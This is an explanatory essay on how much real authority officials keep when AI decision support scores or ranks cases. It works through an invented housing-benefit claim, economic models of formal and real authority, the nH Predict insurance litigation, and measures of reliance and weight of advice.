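# Human authority and procedural fairness in AI-assisted decisions

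## What it means for a person to keep the decision

AI decision support is software that gives a person a score, ranking or recommendation to use in making a decision. Judges see risk scores before they rule on bail, recruiters see ranked lists of applicants, and benefits officers see which claims a model rates as likely to be wrong. Organisations that use such software usually leave the final decision to a person, and they often tell the public this to reassure them. Whether it should reassure anyone depends on how much that person really decides and, separately, on whether the process is fair to the person affected. Economists, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have each studied parts of the subject, sometimes using the same word in different senses, so the terms need to be defined first.

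Housing benefit, a British payment towards the rent of people on low incomes, is a convenient example. Local councils run it under terms set by a national ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). According to Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, one council in three at one time used "risk-based verification", software from private companies that rates claims by risk. The claim and the software described below are invented.

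### One claim, decided three ways

Mrs Doyle is 71 and rents a two-bedroom flat. Her son moved out in March. She wrote to tell the council, which raised her award from £80 to £110 a week because no second adult was left at home to help with the rent. His bank still sends his letters to the flat. In June the council's software, which compares claims with address records, gives her claim a risk score of 82 out of 100 and recommends putting the award back to £80. The claim goes to an officer called Pritchard.

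Suppose Pritchard reads the file before he looks at the score. He finds the March letter and a copy of the son's new tenancy agreement, and decides that £110 is right. Then he opens the score, is surprised by it, and guesses that an old address caused it. He rings Mrs Doyle, who tells him about the bank letters. The award stays at £110.

Now suppose the council has halved Pritchard's team, and he has sixty claims to clear before lunch. The screen shows the recommendation above a "Confirm" button, and opening the file takes two more clicks. He confirms the cut in four seconds, although the software and the council's rules would have let him refuse it.

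Or suppose the council no longer sends Pritchard claims one at a time. The software sets Mrs Doyle's award at £80 and sends her a letter. Pritchard watches a list of the day's decisions and can stop or reverse any of them. He never opens Mrs Doyle's, and the cut takes effect because nobody intervened.

Mrs Doyle is the decision subject throughout, the person the decision is about. The decision-maker is the person or body with the right to make the decision, here the council, acting through Pritchard. The council is still the decision-maker when the software issues the cut on its own, and it has to answer for the cut if Mrs Doyle appeals.

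In an advisory arrangement, the AI suggests or flags, and a person evaluates each case and decides, as when Pritchard takes each claim in turn with the software's suggestion beside it. In a supervisory arrangement, the software decides and he monitors it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction to sort earlier experiments. The supervisory designs it describes vary considerably. In one, a human supervised every algorithmic decision; in another, only those where the system's confidence was low. The main difference between the two arrangements is that if the officer does nothing, claims remain undecided under the advisory one but are still decided under the supervisory one.

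### The right to decide and control over the decision

An officer in an advisory arrangement can have less control than one in a supervisory arrangement, as Pritchard and his "Confirm" button show. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and observes that a superior who knows too little about a proposal will tend to rubber-stamp it. The paper is about human subordinates, but the distinction also applies to software. In his four seconds, Pritchard keeps all of his formal authority and exercises almost no real authority. The people who chose the software's data and settings have the real authority. A supervisor who opened thirty of the day's decisions and read the files properly would control more of what the council pays out than Pritchard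 does on a morning of sixty confirmations.

Public statements about human control tend to concern the formal right to decide. DWP also uses a machine-learning model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a repayable sum for people waiting for their first regular payment. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that an employee reviews the available information on requests the model rates as the highest risk, then approves or declines them. "Real people always make the final call", a DWP spokesperson told the magazine. That may be true, but it leaves open how long the employee spends on a request and how freely the employee departs from the model's warning. It also does not address the earlier step, in which the model selects the requests for review.

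*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) argues that human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise, the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. Pritchard falls short of this test because, although he may override any recommendation, he has no time to find out when he should.

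Zheng and colleagues also tie authority to particular actions, such as proposing, approving or stopping, so a person may have it over one step but not the next. DWP's real housing-benefit scores illustrate this, although unlike the invented software they recommend no award. A model predicts the probability that a claimant's circumstances have changed, and the score affects which claims get a full review. Under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020), councils had to review the 400,000 claims with the highest scores in the country and use DWP's score in preference to any risk indicators of their own, though they had some latitude over claims they had reviewed within the past year. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) drops that requirement. Every live claim still has a score, but councils need not work through the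 claims in score order, and DWP asks them to use local knowledge and experience to choose where to begin.

The score was binding on the choice of claims in 2020 but had become advisory by 2026. It did not determine anyone's entitlement in either year. The council did that by reviewing the claimant's details and evidence. DWP's 2020 funding allowed an average of 57 minutes for each review, including debt recovery, appeals and paperwork.

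The 2020 rule fits a pattern described in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), in which organisational rules give authority to a machine's outputs although the machine does not hold authority in the sense that a human role-holder does. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that an AI system may also acquire informal authority simply because its users believe it is more competent than they are. An officer who believes this will defer to a score even when official circulars allow him to ignore it.

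### Agreement, influence and reliance

A council that wants to know how its officers use the software will probably start by counting how often their final decisions match the AI's recommendations. This count measures agreement, whatever the reason for the match. If the son had still been living at the flat, Pritchard might have read the file carefully and arrived at £80 without any help. The council's records would show the same match as they do for the four-second confirmation.

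Influence is the difference between what a person decides with the AI's output and what they would have decided without it. Pritchard would have paid Mrs Doyle £110 a week if he had seen only the file. If he confirms the cut and pays £80, the software's influence on her award is £30 a week. If he reads the file first and stays at £110, its influence on the award is nil, although the score did prompt him to telephone. Influence is much harder to observe than agreement because Pritchard never decided this same claim without the score.

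Reliance means letting the AI's output settle or shift one's decision. It is appropriate when a person follows good advice and does not follow bad advice. Pritchard relied on bad advice when he confirmed the output, since the son had gone. If he had confirmed the next claim in the queue just as quickly, and that tenant's household really had changed, the award would have been correct, but he would have deserved little credit for it. Someone who confirms everything follows good and bad advice alike, so we can rarely tell from a single claim whether an officer can distinguish the two, and we need to look at a series of decisions.

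An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, as when Pritchard kept the award at £110. An override can be unfair, though people tend to imagine a conscientious official correcting a crude machine. If the software had recommended leaving Mrs Doyle's award alone and Pritchard had cut it because he found her rude on the telephone, that would also have been an override.

Acceptance is an attitude, a willingness to use a system or to be judged with its help. Pritchard may loathe the software and still confirm everything it recommends to finish sooner, while a colleague who thinks highly of it may override it every week. Mrs Doyle can also be content or unhappy that a computer had a part in her case, and her view may differ from both of theirs.

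### Fair results and fair procedures

None of this yet shows whether the council treated Mrs Doyle fairly. Distributive fairness concerns whether she gets what she is due and whether people in the same position get the same outcome. Procedural fairness concerns how the council reaches that outcome. A large part of it is voice, the decision subject's opportunity to present her case to someone who considers it.

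An unfair procedure can produce a right answer. Suppose that, in Mrs Doyle's case, the son had never left, so that £80 is exactly what the rules prescribe. Pritchard confirms the cut in four seconds. Nobody has asked Mrs Doyle anything or looked at her file, and the letter gives no reason she could dispute. She still has a complaint even though the sum is correct, because the council would have treated her the same way if the sum had been wrong.

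A fair procedure can also produce a wrong decision. Suppose Pritchard reads every page, rings Mrs Doyle, goes through the figures with her and sends her a draft to check. The landlord's letter contains a misprint in the rent, which neither of them has any reason to doubt, so she loses £6 a week until the next review. The decision is mistaken and the council should repay her, but it is hard to say what was unfair about the procedure. Fair procedures still often make decisions more accurate, if only because claimants know things that are not in their files.

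"Fair" also has two meanings, which has caused much confusion. It can refer to a standard that a procedure meets or fails regardless of how anyone feels about it, such as whether Mrs Doyle learned what the council held against her and could answer before it decided. It can also refer to people's perceptions, which are the subject of much of the empirical research. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, co-written by the Yale psychologist Tom Tyler, defines procedural justice as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures. Tyler's *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* distinguishes research on public perceptions of the courts from work that counts erroneous verdicts and punishments that depart from objective standards. Survey evidence that claimants trust a procedure is not enough by itself to show that the procedure deserves their trust.

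A person can feel heard without having any influence on the decision. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the psychology of procedure, describes a civil case in which the lawyers and the judge worked out a settlement while the clients were absent. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe, called her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. She may well have felt that the court had heard her, but the terms had been worked out before she spoke. MacCoun worries that authorities can use the appearance of fair procedure as an easy way to win people over and distract them from biased outcomes. He suggests that researchers compare what people believe about a procedure with how it actually determines outcomes, which they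 can do without first settling what a just outcome would be. In Mrs Doyle's case, that means finding out whether anything she said on the telephone could still have changed the award.

### Two people's control

The word "control" can be similarly misleading. In discussions of AI, human control nearly always means the official's control, such as Pritchard's power to check, stop or overrule the software. In the psychology of procedure, it has mostly meant control by the people whose case is being decided. The early researchers whose work MacCoun reviews distinguished "process control", the disputants' ability to influence the presentation of evidence and arguments, from "decision control", their ability to shape the outcome directly. Mrs Doyle has no decision control, since nobody sets their own housing benefit. She can have some process control, but Pritchard's authority over the software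 does not give it to her.

If the council lost Mrs Doyle's March letter, Pritchard could ignore the score, read the rest of the file carefully, and still cut her award on his own judgement because nothing in the file mentioned her son's departure. He would have full control over the AI, but she would have had no part in the decision. If she could instead mark her son's address as out of date on a website, the software could recalculate and restore the £110 without any official being involved. She would have changed the evidence and therefore the result, but she might reasonably feel that she had only corrected a form and that nobody had listened to her.

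Pritchard's control helps her only if what she knows reaches him before the decision is fixed, he takes it seriously, and he can act on it. A clerk who listens sympathetically but cannot change the award does not meet the last condition. Yurrita and colleagues define human intervention as mediation of an algorithm's output by someone with the competence and authority to change it. They also note that Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, lists human intervention, the right to express one's point of view, and the right to contest the decision as separate safeguards against fully automated decisions. Listing them separately suggests that an official's involvement does not by itself secure the other two.

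DWP's circulars also keep the two kinds of control separate, whether or not anyone planned it. Between 2020 and 2026, councils became free to depart from the order of the risk scores, but the claimant's part changed much less. In 2020 she had to supply all her details again for a full review. In 2026 the council is to seek evidence from her or her representative, in person, by telephone, online or by post. Supplying documents on request lets her correct the facts but falls some way short of letting her argue her case.

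## How control can pass to the AI while a person keeps the final say

Pritchard could end up confirming whatever the software recommends without being lazy or frightened. Aghion and Tirole built a mathematical model in which rubber-stamping is often a superior's best choice. The model also applies to AI decision support if the official is treated as the superior, who has formal authority, and the AI as the subordinate, an adviser that may have better information.

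### Why an uninformed official approves

The official faces several options that look alike to her at first. At least one would do so much damage that she would rather do nothing than choose blindly. She can put effort into studying the case. She has probability E of learning what every option is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser has probability e of learning the same facts. It then recommends an option, and she decides.

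When the person with the final say knows the facts, she picks the option she likes best, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser knows them, her best move is to approve the recommendation, as long as their aims overlap to some degree, because any other choice would be a guess. If neither knows them, she leaves things as they are.

The adviser therefore has real authority when it is informed and the official is not. If each becomes informed independently of the other, the probability of this is (1 − E)e. With E = 0.3 and e = 0.9, that is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Out of 100 cases, the official has formal authority over all of them, but the adviser settles 63. She settles 30 on her own knowledge, and nothing happens in the remaining 7.

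Approving 63 recommendations does the official no harm if she would have chosen the same options herself. Aghion and Tirole measure the overlap in aims with a "congruence" parameter, α, which in the simplest version of their model is the probability that both parties prefer the same option. If α is 0.8, about 50 of the 63 are recommendations she would have agreed with, and about 13 are ones she would have rejected had she known the facts.

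The official also chooses how hard to study, and a better adviser gives her less reason to study hard. Let B be the value to her of getting her preferred option. If she doesn't learn the facts, the adviser still supplies an option worth αB on average in a fraction e of cases, so her gain from learning them is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts this gain from 0.60B to 0.28B. A council that buys better software should therefore not assume that its officers will keep checking as much as before.

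### Where software differs from a subordinate

Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has his own interests and may favour a project because it is easier to carry out or better for his career. Software has no such interests, but its designer has a product to sell to customers and may have built it to find savings. In that case, α measures the overlap between the official's aims and those the designer built into the software. The official may have no way of knowing what the built-in aims are.

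In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends no action. A risk-scoring program, however, usually returns a score for every claim, even when the data behind it are poor. If the official cannot tell which scores are well founded, she will approve 70 recommendations out of 100 instead of 63, and the extra 7 will have no sound basis.

The model also gives each case wholly to one party or the other. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) instead treats authority as a matter of degree. An organisation gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1, and the remaining weight goes to a separately validated recommendation. This method suits decisions about an amount of money better than yes-or-no decisions.

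Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that an official who knows the facts will act on them. People sometimes defer to a machine even when their own evidence contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. Their employer may also punish them for disagreeing with the machine.

### When a better AI gives people less reason to look

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the 1997 model to an organisation that must decide whether a person or an AI should have the final say. In one example, a hiring manager may notice things about an applicant that are not on the CV, but may also want to discriminate by race or gender.

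Their notation swaps the letters used above, so let q be the AI's probability of learning what the options are worth and h the person's. The AI learns without extra effort and, when it succeeds, identifies the option the organisation prefers. The person has to make an effort to learn, and she prefers an option that is worth only α times as much to the organisation as its own preferred option. The organisation's preferred option is worth only β times as much to her as her own. She knows how good the AI is before she decides how hard to work. The party without the final say then reports what it has learned, and the other party chooses.

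If the AI has the final say, the person's findings matter only when the AI has learned nothing, so her gain from investigating is (1 − q)b, where b is the value she puts on getting her way. If she has the final say, her findings always count, but she can still fall back on the AI when she has none, so her gain is (1 − qβ)b. Because β is at most 1, she works at least as hard with the final say as without it. In either arrangement she works less as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

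In their simplest version, b is 1 and the cost of effort h is h²/2, so h equals the gain from investigating. The table uses this version for an organisation whose best outcome is worth 100, with illustrative values of 0.8 for α and 0.5 for β.

| AI's chance of being informed (q) | Person's chance (h), person decides | Value to organisation, person decides | Person's chance (h), AI decides | Value to organisation, AI decides |
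|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 72.5 | 0.50 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 78.1 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 84.5 | 0.10 | 90.8 |

An AI that is informed half the time and has the final say brings in 50 from its own choices. When the AI is uninformed, the person is informed only half the time, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 80, or 20. The total of 70 is less than the organisation had without any AI. Leaving the final say with the person recovers some of the loss, because she investigates more. If the AI is informed 90% of the time, her investigating less hardly matters, and the organisation does best to let the AI decide.

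An organisation with a middling AI may therefore do better to leave the decision with a person, or to choose a less reliable AI than it could have bought. Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation can sometimes benefit from a biased AI. If the AI's recommendations are bad enough for the person, she will work harder to avoid having to rely on them. They call such an AI "antagonistic".

The size of the effect depends heavily on how people respond. In the table's version, a person with no AI investigates so hard that she always succeeds, which makes the first row look better than it otherwise would. The paper also shows that a better AI always benefits the organisation if the person's effort falls slowly enough as the AI improves, or if her aims are far enough from the organisation's. It has no data on which of these conditions holds in real offices. The manager in its model works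 only to get her own way, without professional pride or a duty to give reasons. Evidence on the general question is also limited. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred technology at work and found direct evidence on the allocation of decision authority in only 14.

These payoffs don't include the effects on applicants. If a company chose a biased tool to keep its managers alert, applicants the tool was biased against would be harmed whenever a manager failed to investigate.

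### Who looks first

Both models start with a case in front of a person, but many cases never get that far. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs. Software ranks them and rejects the bottom 800. A recruiter reads the other 200 carefully, disregards the ranking and picks ten people. The company can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired, but the software alone decided 80% of the applications.

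Suppose that 100 of the applicants are strong and the software keeps 85 of them. The recruiter cannot hire any of the other 15, however good her judgement. If she departs from the ranking in half of the files she reads, an auditor will see an override rate of 50% and consider her independent-minded, even though those overrides cover only 10% of all applications. If she also read 40 of the rejected files at random, there would still be nearly a 50% chance that none of them came from a strong applicant.

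For the 800 rejected applicants, this is a supervisory arrangement at best, since each rejection stands unless someone seeks it out. The person who chose the cut-off has much of the real authority. Moving the cut-off to reject 700 people instead of 800 would send another hundred to the recruiter without any change to the software.

If the recruiter only ever had time to read 200 of the 1,000 files, the software's ranking should be compared with how she chose those 200 before. She may have read the first 200 to arrive, and a reasonable ranking could well treat a strong late applicant better. However, the company's mistakes become less varied. An applicant she missed for applying late could apply early elsewhere, while one whose CV the software misreads may face the same software at the next company.

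Screening can also shift control without rejecting anyone. DWP's 2020 rule on housing-benefit reviews, for example, left council officers little say in whose award came under suspicion.

### Who sets the options

An official may also depend on an AI system for the options to choose from. Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever controls which options and evidence appear can shape a decision without any right to approve it. This matters more with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because they propose actions and give reasons for them, whereas older scoring programs produced a number.

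In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) describes three levels of control over such a system. The vendor trains it towards values such as safety and honesty, in a process called alignment. The organisation that buys it writes standing instructions and designs the workflow. The individual user asks the questions. The organisation and the user can change the system's recommendations only within limits set by the vendor. Park calls the recommendations within those limits the behavioural feasible set.

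The formal definition starts with how often the system recommends each option under neutral wording, a pattern that Park writes as p₀. The feasible set contains every pattern p whose distance from p₀ is no more than a budget, κ. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To reverse a recommendation, the organisation has to move the system at least as far as an even split between two options. If the system recommends one option 90% of the time, this requires a budget of about 0.51. At 99%, the required budget is about 1.61, roughly three times as much.

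Nobody outside the vendor can observe κ, so Park tested whether recommendations would reverse in practice, using 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it or halt production and find the source. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis, and competition. The pressure always favoured the option that departed from the vendor's presumed values, such as keeping the plant running.

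The clearest comparison is between two versions of Llama 3.1, from before and after Meta's final training. In dilemmas where a model first favoured the cautious option, pressure reversed the earlier version's recommendation in 20 of 30 tests and the later version's in 5 of 57. A small OpenAI model changed its recommendation in 15 of 60 tests and a small Anthropic model in 1 of 60. The OpenAI model did so in 78% of the tests about the welfare of third parties and in none about honesty or physical safety.

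These results alone do not show that the systems advise badly. An adviser should keep recommending a halt at the food plant after hearing about the shareholders. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, so a patient user might shift the models further than the tests did. All four models are small, and the rates may not hold for larger ones. The Llama comparison is good evidence that a vendor's training can set a recommendation in advance. But it covers everything the final training changed, including the model's ability to follow instructions at all.

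In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. The earlier version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers, and the later one did so in 28%. The share of answers that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. A manager who asked either version for neutral advice would have received advice that reflected a set of priorities, and would have had little chance of noticing this without comparing the two versions.

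The manager can still reject the advice. But if she rewords her question and gets the same answer, she would be wrong to treat it as a second opinion, because both answers reflect the same training.

### What the official sees, and for how long

Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the official can verify at once, from soft information, which she can only take as a suggestion. Mrs Doyle's risk score of 82 is soft. A statement such as "The son's bank still has this address" would be hard, and Pritchard would know from it what to ask on the telephone. A summary written by a language model can be softer than it looks if the omitted passages can be opened in two clicks but nobody opens them.

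Hard information also gives an uninformed official some leverage. In one variation of the model, she knows that one of the serious options would harm her, but not which one. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate discloses enough to rule that option out. An officer could likewise refuse to cut any award until the software shows the record behind its recommendation, provided it can show that record and his manager lets him wait.

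The official also needs time. When a superior oversees several subordinates, Aghion and Tirole assume that her burden depends on the total attention she gives them. If the quality of the advice stays the same, she spreads the same total attention over all her cases, so doubling the caseload halves her chance of being informed about each one. For an official who starts at E = 0.3, that chance drops to 0.15, and the adviser's real authority rises from 63% of cases to 76.5%, even though she follows the same policy and her employer has not changed her powers.

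In the original setting, overloading managers had a benefit because subordinates who expect less interference investigate more. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm will always overload its managers to some extent. A scoring program does not investigate more when the officers above it are busy, so a council that cuts its team loses control without gaining this benefit.

Urgency has a similar effect. If every day of checking delays a decision that will soon be out of date, the official does best to stop checking early, or not to check at all if she trusts the adviser enough. Late involvement can also weaken a person's control. In one of Aghion and Tirole's examples, outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they take no interest in it until it arrives.

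### Targets and the nH Predict case

An official may have the facts, the time and the right to disagree with the AI, and still follow it because her employer judges her by how closely she does so. The best-known allegations of this kind concern naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, and its program nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with similar ones. The allegations involve patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies sell as an alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people.

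Ross and Herman, reporters for the medical news outlet STAT, investigated the program in 2023. They wrote about one patient, Mrs Walter, whose nursing home stay was covered by a different insurer that had hired naviHealth to manage such stays. The algorithm estimated that she would need 16.6 days. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in asserting that she had recovered enough to lose her coverage, according to records STAT obtained.

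In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed this to 1%, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database that draws on documents STAT obtained. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% is about four. The Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series *Denied by AI* describes the 1% as an overall target, so one patient may have been able to stay longer if others left early. It also reports that employees faced dismissal if they strayed too far from the predictions. One case manager told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind with paperwork.

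The company's physician reviewers might have corrected for this, but they reportedly deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*).

UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the nH Predict algorithm was "merely a guide". In court they have denied using it at all, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The order came in a class action by patients and the families of patients who had died. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used the program in place of physicians and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. They also allege that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against denied claims. Even if accurate, that figure does not give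 the error rate for all denials, because the patients who appeal may have the strongest cases.

These are the plaintiffs' allegations, not judicial findings. Judge John Tunheim had to treat the factual allegations as true when he ruled on the insurer's motion to dismiss. He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith proceed. He could assess those two by comparing the insurer's conduct with the promise in its own documents that its clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions, and that did not require him to rule on Medicare's standards.

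On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to a law firm's note, ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court allowed this because the remaining legal claims depend on whether the insurer kept its contractual promises. In August 2026 the two sides were still disputing whether the insurer could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

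If STAT's account is right, the formula (1 − E)e would have badly underestimated the algorithm's influence on these decisions. An experienced case manager who knows her patient might have an E of 0.9. If e is also 0.9, the algorithm would decide only 9% of cases under the formula. But the formula works only if she acts on what she knows, and a target enforced by the threat of dismissal gives her a strong reason not to. Training her better or showing her more of the file would not have helped much. Aghion and Tirole discuss performance measures, but theirs reward the subordinate for good proposals, whereas naviHealth's reportedly applied to the people who could disagree with the algorithm.

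Managers, rather than the algorithm, set the 1% target, and they could have chosen 20% or no target at all, so much of the real authority over how long patients stayed would have been theirs. The alleged handling of appeals would also have weakened the patients' position. The plaintiffs say that when a patient won an appeal, the insurer immediately issued another denial, and this repeated until patients gave up. The judge, assuming the allegation was true, treated it as one reason to let the plaintiffs sue without first finishing the appeals process.

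## How acceptance, reliance and influence are measured

naviHealth reportedly judged its case managers by how closely patients' stays matched the algorithm's projections. An auditor who took that figure as a measure of the algorithm's influence could badly overstate it, since some case managers would have arrived at the same number of days on their own.

### Ninety matches in a hundred decisions

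Suppose a benefits officer called Hale decides 100 claims. For each one, software recommends either cutting the award or leaving it alone, and her decision matches the recommendation in 90. In 85 of those 90, she would have made the same decision from the file alone. The software therefore changed only five of her decisions, assuming it did not change any of the 10 that went against its recommendation. Judged by the 90 matches alone, she would appear to have handed over nearly all her authority.

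Another officer with 90 matches might have made only 50 of those decisions without the software, so the software would have changed the other 40. The council's records would look the same for both officers. High agreement is especially uninformative when developers have trained the software on officers' past decisions, because the software then predicts what they would have done anyway.

Five changed decisions may also understate how readily Hale defers to the software. She and the software initially disagreed on 15 claims, and she switched to its answer on five of them, or a third. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this share the reliance level in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define it only for cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, because otherwise nobody can tell whose answer the person is following. Hale's agreement with the software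 is 90%, its influence is 5% of her decisions, and her reliance level is 33%.

### Asking for the decision twice

The auditor could calculate the last two figures only if she knew what Hale would have decided alone. Psychologists who study advice find this out by asking twice. In their judge-advisor design, the "judge" (anyone with a decision to make, not necessarily in a court) gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

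weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a case manager thinks a patient needs 24 days in a nursing home, the algorithm projects 16, and she settles on 20. The weight of advice is (20 − 24) / (16 − 24), or 0.5, so she has moved halfway toward the projection. It would be 1 if she had adopted the projection and 0 if she had stayed at 24.

Suppose two colleagues both settle on 17 days, one day from the projection. One started at 24, so her weight of advice is 0.88. The other started at 17 and never moved, so hers is 0. Their final answers alone would not show this difference. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) therefore uses the weight of advice in an experiment where 1,000 recruits estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model.

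The formula works poorly when the first answer is close to the advice. If a case manager goes from 17 days to 14 after seeing a projection of 16, her weight of advice is 3, which is hard to interpret. If her first answer equals the projection, the formula divides by zero. One of the summaries in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves out rounds where the gap between the first answer and the advice is under five units, and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. The paper compares the result with a pooled estimate in which larger gaps count for more.

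Cutting off the ratios hides movement away from the advice. Someone who moves away from it, going from 24 days to 26, has a weight of −0.25, but the cut-off changes this to 0, as if she had ignored the advice. The apartment study's formula ignores the direction of movement, so it would count the same change as 0.25 towards the advice. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a team whose members always move halfway to the advice or from one where half the members adopt every projection and the rest ignore them all.

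### When the first answer is no longer independent

In many offices the score is already on the screen when the official opens the case, so there is no first answer to record. Researchers can ask for one in an experiment before showing the score, but an official who has committed to an answer may be less willing to follow the score than one who saw it from the start. The experiment would then underestimate the software's influence in those offices.

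In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, some participants saw the AI's advice together with the question, and others answered before they saw it. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups. Equal accuracy also would not establish equal influence, because advice can change many decisions without affecting accuracy if it improves as many as it worsens.

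A person's first answer can also reflect the AI's influence if they have used the system before. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports that people who constantly saw an algorithm's advice learned to imitate its past predictions in their own first answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues had 46 people distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever with the help of an AI system. After registering their study plan, the researchers noticed that repeated use of the system could shift people's judgements even before the advice appeared, so they added trial order to their analysis.

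This drift can lower the weight of advice while the AI's influence grows. Suppose the case manager who once would have said 24 days has now seen hundreds of projections. Her first answer for a similar patient is 18, the projection is 16, and she settles on 17. The formula gives a weight of advice of 0.5, but measured from the 24 days she would have chosen before she used the algorithm, it is 0.88. The apartment study avoided this problem by collecting first estimates for all twelve apartments before participants heard that there was a model. That is practical in an experiment but not in an office that has used the software for years.

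### Right advice and wrong advice

The weight of advice measures how far people shift their judgements towards the advice, whether or not they should. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that account for whether the advice is correct. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong judgements that a person corrects after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially correct judgements that a person keeps after receiving wrong advice.

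The table gives the details of Hale's 100 claims and includes a colleague, Orme, who makes the same first judgements and receives the same advice.

| First judgement | AI's advice | Claims | Hale switches to the AI's answer | Orme switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Same as the AI's | Right in 75, wrong in 10 | 85 | – | – |

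Hale's relative AI reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. She keeps four of her five right answers against wrong advice, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. Orme's figures are 10% and 20%. Both officers agree with the software in 90 claims, and each changes five decisions because of it. But Hale goes from 80 right decisions to 83 after seeing its advice, and Orme goes from 80 to 77.

Both measures leave out the 85 claims where the officer and the software agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it makes a major ethical difference whether an official dropped the right answer because of bad advice or would have been wrong anyway. An older approach ignores the official's first judgement and counts every match with wrong advice as over-reliance. By that count, Hale over-relies on the software in 11 of the 15 claims where it is wrong, or 73%. She starts with the right answer in five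 of those 15 claims and switches to the software's wrong answer in one of the five, or 20%.

Leaving out cases where the advice matches the person's initial decision can miss a harmful effect, because advice that confirms a mistake may stop an official from checking further. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) withheld confirming advice from participants after a trial run with ten students, in which nobody who received such advice changed their decision. But an experiment in which people only choose between two answers would not detect that an officer had planned to ring the claimant and decided not to because the software agreed with them.

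Neither measure is much use without the other. Relative self-reliance is high for anyone who rarely changes her mind, however poor her judgement. If a person switches at the same rate after right and wrong advice, her two percentages add up to 100, so only a total above 100 suggests that she can tell right advice from wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. People who saw only the verdict switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases where it was right and they were wrong (relative AI reliance), and kept their own answer in 71.9% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). The paper takes the higher figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But they switched to wrong answers 28.1% of the time,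 almost as often as they switched to right ones, so a general reluctance to change answers would explain the figure equally well. Their first answers were right only 55.5% of the time, which is close to guesswork, and the researchers had selected reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time.

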